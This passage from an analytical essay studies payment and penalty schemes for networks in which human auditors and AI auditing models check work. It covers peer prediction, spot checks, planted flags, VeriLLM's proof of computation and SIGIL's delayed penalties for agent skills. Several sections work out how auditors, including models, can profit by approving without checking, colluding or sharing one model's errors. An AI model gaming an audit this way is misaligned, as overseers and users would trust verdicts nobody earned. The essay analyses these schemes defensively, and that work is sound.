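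Owners would therefore gain by all choosing the same popular model, even a poor one. The network could refuse to pair auditors that use the same model, but it would have to verify which model each one runs. Different models can also share mistakes, and the payment rule would pay their owners extra for those mistakes.

### Spot checks with flat pay

A network can limit these problems by having trusted experts re-examine a random share of segments. For the votes that no expert checks, it could use peer prediction to set payments or pay the same amount for each vote.

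Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every universal peer-prediction rule they knew of is a worse choice than flat pay with spot checks, even though peer prediction uses more information. With flat pay and spot checks, careful work can be the best choice whatever other people do. Peer prediction needs at least as many spot checks to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone, which is a weaker guarantee.

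For example, suppose the experts are always right, checking costs an auditor 2, and the network pays 100 times the agreement rule. On a spot-checked segment, the rule compares the auditor's vote with the expert's. At b = 80%, an honest auditor with a 30% error rate then earns 12.8 on average, and a lazy one earns zero. If the other segments earn flat pay, checking is worthwhile when experts review more than about 16% of segments (2 / 12.8).

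If the network uses peer prediction on the unchecked segments, honest auditors earn 5.1 on each, while auditors in a group that votes by counting characters earn 50. Experts then have to check at least 81% of segments for honesty to be more profitable. Each lazy auditor is also much harder to lure away from the group, because an auditor who leaves gives up the 50, whereas with flat pay an auditor gains nothing by matching the others.

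The strength of this objection depends on whether auditors would coordinate in this way. If everyone starts out honest, peer prediction in this example keeps them honest without spot checks, since 5.1 is more than the cost of a check. Flat pay would still need a 16% spot-check rate. Secret votes and random committees make it harder for auditors to agree on a code, though copies of one model already share one.

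Gao and colleagues also assume that the designer doesn't care how much the rewards cost. That is reasonable for grades or badges, but a network that pays money would also pay rubber-stampers for every unchecked vote. Gao and colleagues suggest that future work account for the cost of rewards, and that a network could vary the chance of a spot check based on the votes it receives.

In 2015, Luca de Alfaro and co-authors proposed combining spot checks with peer prediction in layers. Trusted graders check the students in the top layer, and peer prediction rewards the students in the layers below. If the top layer has good enough incentives, honesty is the only equilibrium in every layer, but every student has to know which layer they are in. James Wright and co-authors reported in 2015 that a system of flat pay with spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

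TRUST has no trusted experts, and planted errors are only a partial substitute because they test only whether auditors reject incorrect segments. The network would also need to plant segments it knows to be correct.

### Peer prediction with planted flags

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) combines peer prediction with the harmless flags from *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. The network plants the flags at a known rate, so it can set payments for exactly that rate.

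Each verifier reports that a stage of the work is normal, carries a particular flag, or is a cheat. The network compares this report with every other verifier's, looks up each pair in a table of scores, and pays the verifier the average score. To set the scores, it solves a linear program, which means finding the best numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. The inequalities ensure that, if everyone else is honest, a verifier who checks honestly makes at least a chosen margin of profit, and one who follows any lazy or dishonest strategy loses at least that margin.

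In their numerical example, half of the stages carry one of two flags. A verifier reruns a random half of the stages and reports the others as normal. Rerunning a normal stage costs 1, and identifying a flag or a cheat costs 2. With a margin of 0.2, the scores are:

| Own report | Other reports normal | Other reports flag A | Other reports flag B | Other reports cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
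| Flag A | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| Flag B | −1.54 | −4.46 | 6.47 | −1.24 |
| Cheat | −2.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 7.40 |

If the other verifiers are honest, a verifier who always reports "normal" without checking loses 0.22 per stage, while an honest verifier makes 0.28 on average after costs. This holds as long as fewer than 4.5% of proofs are dishonest, even if no prover cheats, which avoids the verifier's dilemma.

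When every verifier reports "normal" without looking, each comparison scores 2.10 and nobody has any costs, so verifiers earn more than seven times as much as they would by being honest. No single verifier gains by starting to check. Skipping the work pays better than doing it once about 23% of the others skip it. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' guarantees, which assume that nearly everyone else is honest. Under the formula they prove, the tolerable share of colluding or malicious verifiers is only about 1.4% for these scores. Wider margins and larger payments can raise that share, up to a limit.

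The protection against collusion works only if colluders don't share what they observe. If they do share, they gain by all submitting the same report, and Zhao and colleagues prove that any rule that averages pairwise scores and favors agreement has this problem. The researchers suggest this kind of collusion may be fairly harmless, because at least one member of the group did the work. But the network still loses independent checks, as it does when Bittensor's validators copy one another.

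The existence proof also requires that honest work never looks like cheating. That is reasonable when a verifier reruns a computation and compares numbers. TRUST's human auditors fall far short of it because they are expected to reject 30% of correct segments. A network could try a version of the method that puts harmless markers in the text, but it would then be paying people to find markers rather than to check whether the text is correct.

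### Proof that the model ran

To stop owners from submitting approvals without running their auditing models, a network can demand evidence of the computation.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, designed such a system for networks in which strangers run language models for one another. One node runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of its hidden states, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token. Other nodes then check the result in four steps:

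1. Each verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the same model.
2. It commits to a fingerprint of the hidden states it obtained.
3. After all the commitments are in, a verifiable source of randomness picks a few positions.
4. The verifier reveals its numbers at those positions, and a program on the blockchain compares them with the first node's, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.

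A verifier whose numbers don't match loses some of its stake. A verifier that skipped the computation has no numbers of its own to reveal, and it can't copy the other nodes' numbers because they are still hidden when it commits. Nodes also can't tell whether a job is a verification or a customer's request, so they can't skip the computation only when verifying.

An honest verifier will also fail to match if the first node cheated. The protocol therefore has separate comparison rules for different attacks and allows one appeal to a fresh set of verifiers. Wang and colleagues say that with these measures, an honest majority across the whole network is enough, even if dishonest nodes control one committee. The appeal matters because if 30% of nodes are dishonest, they hold a majority on about one in six five-node committees.

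They put the cost of verification at about 1% of the original run. Language models write one token at a time, but a verifier already has the whole answer and can process it in a single parallel pass. Their formula gives the relative cost as the prompt's share of all tokens, which is 1% only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. An auditing model usually reads a long passage and writes a short verdict. With 500 tokens of prompt and 5 of verdict, the formula gives 99%. The relative cost would fall again if the auditing model wrote long reasoning before it voted.

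For TRUST, this kind of evidence would stop owners from collecting pay for audits that never took place. Nodes also register which model they host, which would help a network avoid pairing nodes that host the same model. But like the proof of independent execution proposed for Truebit, this evidence doesn't show that a model is good at finding errors, and it doesn't cover human auditors.

### Penalties that arrive later

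Some bad approvals are discovered later, and a network can then penalize the auditors responsible. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that people install in AI agents. A malicious skill can steal passwords or take over the agent, so the paper's system, SIGIL, has at least five auditors vote on each skill before it can be offered.

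SIGIL weights votes by reputation, which ranges from 0 to 1,000, and approves a skill if at least 60% of the weight says it is safe. Auditors whose votes match the verdict earn a reward in proportion to their reputation. Those whose votes don't match lose twice the full reward immediately. If a later audit finds that an approved skill is malicious, each auditor who approved it loses the same amount from their stake, plus 30 reputation points. Auditors who voted against it share 40% of the confiscated money, the person who reported the problem gets 30%, and the network keeps the rest. If no problem appears during a monitoring period, the auditors who approved the skill gain 15 reputation points.

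Shen and colleagues give a proof that honest auditing is the only equilibrium. In the proof, a developer chooses whether to submit a benign or a malicious skill, and one auditor chooses whether to vote truthfully or wrongly. The other 19 auditors always vote truthfully, so a truthful vote always earns the reward and a wrong one always brings the penalty. A bribe for a wrong vote is never large enough to cover that penalty.

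The proof leaves out the effort of checking and the possibility that an auditor approves without looking. Adding both breaks the result. In the claimed equilibrium, developers submit only benign skills, so, as in the verifier's dilemma, an auditor who approves everything gets the full reward without doing the work.

In a 600-round simulation in the same paper, auditors who vote correctly 80% of the time increase their balance from 100 to 148, while auditors who are always right reach 189. If 80% of skills were safe, a rubber-stamper would also be right 80% of the time and should do about as well as the first group. However, the simulation pays everyone as if they had full reputation. Under the actual rule, an auditor with 80% accuracy and the final reputation that the simulation gives the 80% group (327) would lose money, and one with 70% accuracy would lose more.

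Blanket approval may often be wrong for skills. Shen and colleagues cite a scan that found a security issue in 37% of 3,984 skills on one marketplace. If all of those deserve rejection, a rubber-stamper is right 63% of the time and loses money in SIGIL even at full reputation.

The later penalty matters most when the whole committee is lazy, because the immediate scoring then favors approval. Suppose one of five auditors, with full reputation, knows that a skill is malicious and the other four approve it. Leaving aside fees and changes in reputation, approving earns one reward now and loses two if the truth comes out. Rejecting loses two rewards now and earns 3.2 if the truth comes out. Rejecting is better only if the chance of exposure is above 58%.

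In the same calculation for TRUST, the necessary penalty grows quickly as fewer errors are discovered. At b = 80%, a rubber-stamper approves 20 flawed segments in 100, and an honest auditor with a 30% error rate approves 6. If a check costs 2 and every bad approval is discovered, an extra penalty of about 21 for each one makes checking worthwhile. The penalty has to be about 206 if one in ten is discovered, and about 2,060 if one in a hundred is.

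An auditor can collect rewards for months and withdraw their stake before anyone discovers the damage, unless the network keeps the stake locked. VeriLLM makes nodes that leave wait a fixed period before they can withdraw their stake, which works when disputes arise quickly. To cover errors that take years to surface, the network would have to lock up honest auditors' money for just as long.

Somebody also has to establish that the approval was wrong. SIGIL uses a second audit for this, and if it confirms the first verdict, the person who complained pays for the second audit. If the pool is full of rubber-stampers, the second audit would also approve the output, and people would have to pay for reporting real problems.

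Many errors would never surface. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that audits can miss harmful behavior that stays within a skill's declared permissions. Errors in reasoning are often harder to notice because the final answer may still be right, which leaves a customer who sees only the result with nothing to complain about.

Wrong rejections are even less likely to be discovered. A rejected skill never runs, so no later event can show that it was safe. An auditor who rejects everything therefore never faces a delayed penalty. SIGIL relies on the immediate vote to punish such an auditor, which works only while most of the committee is willing to approve good skills.
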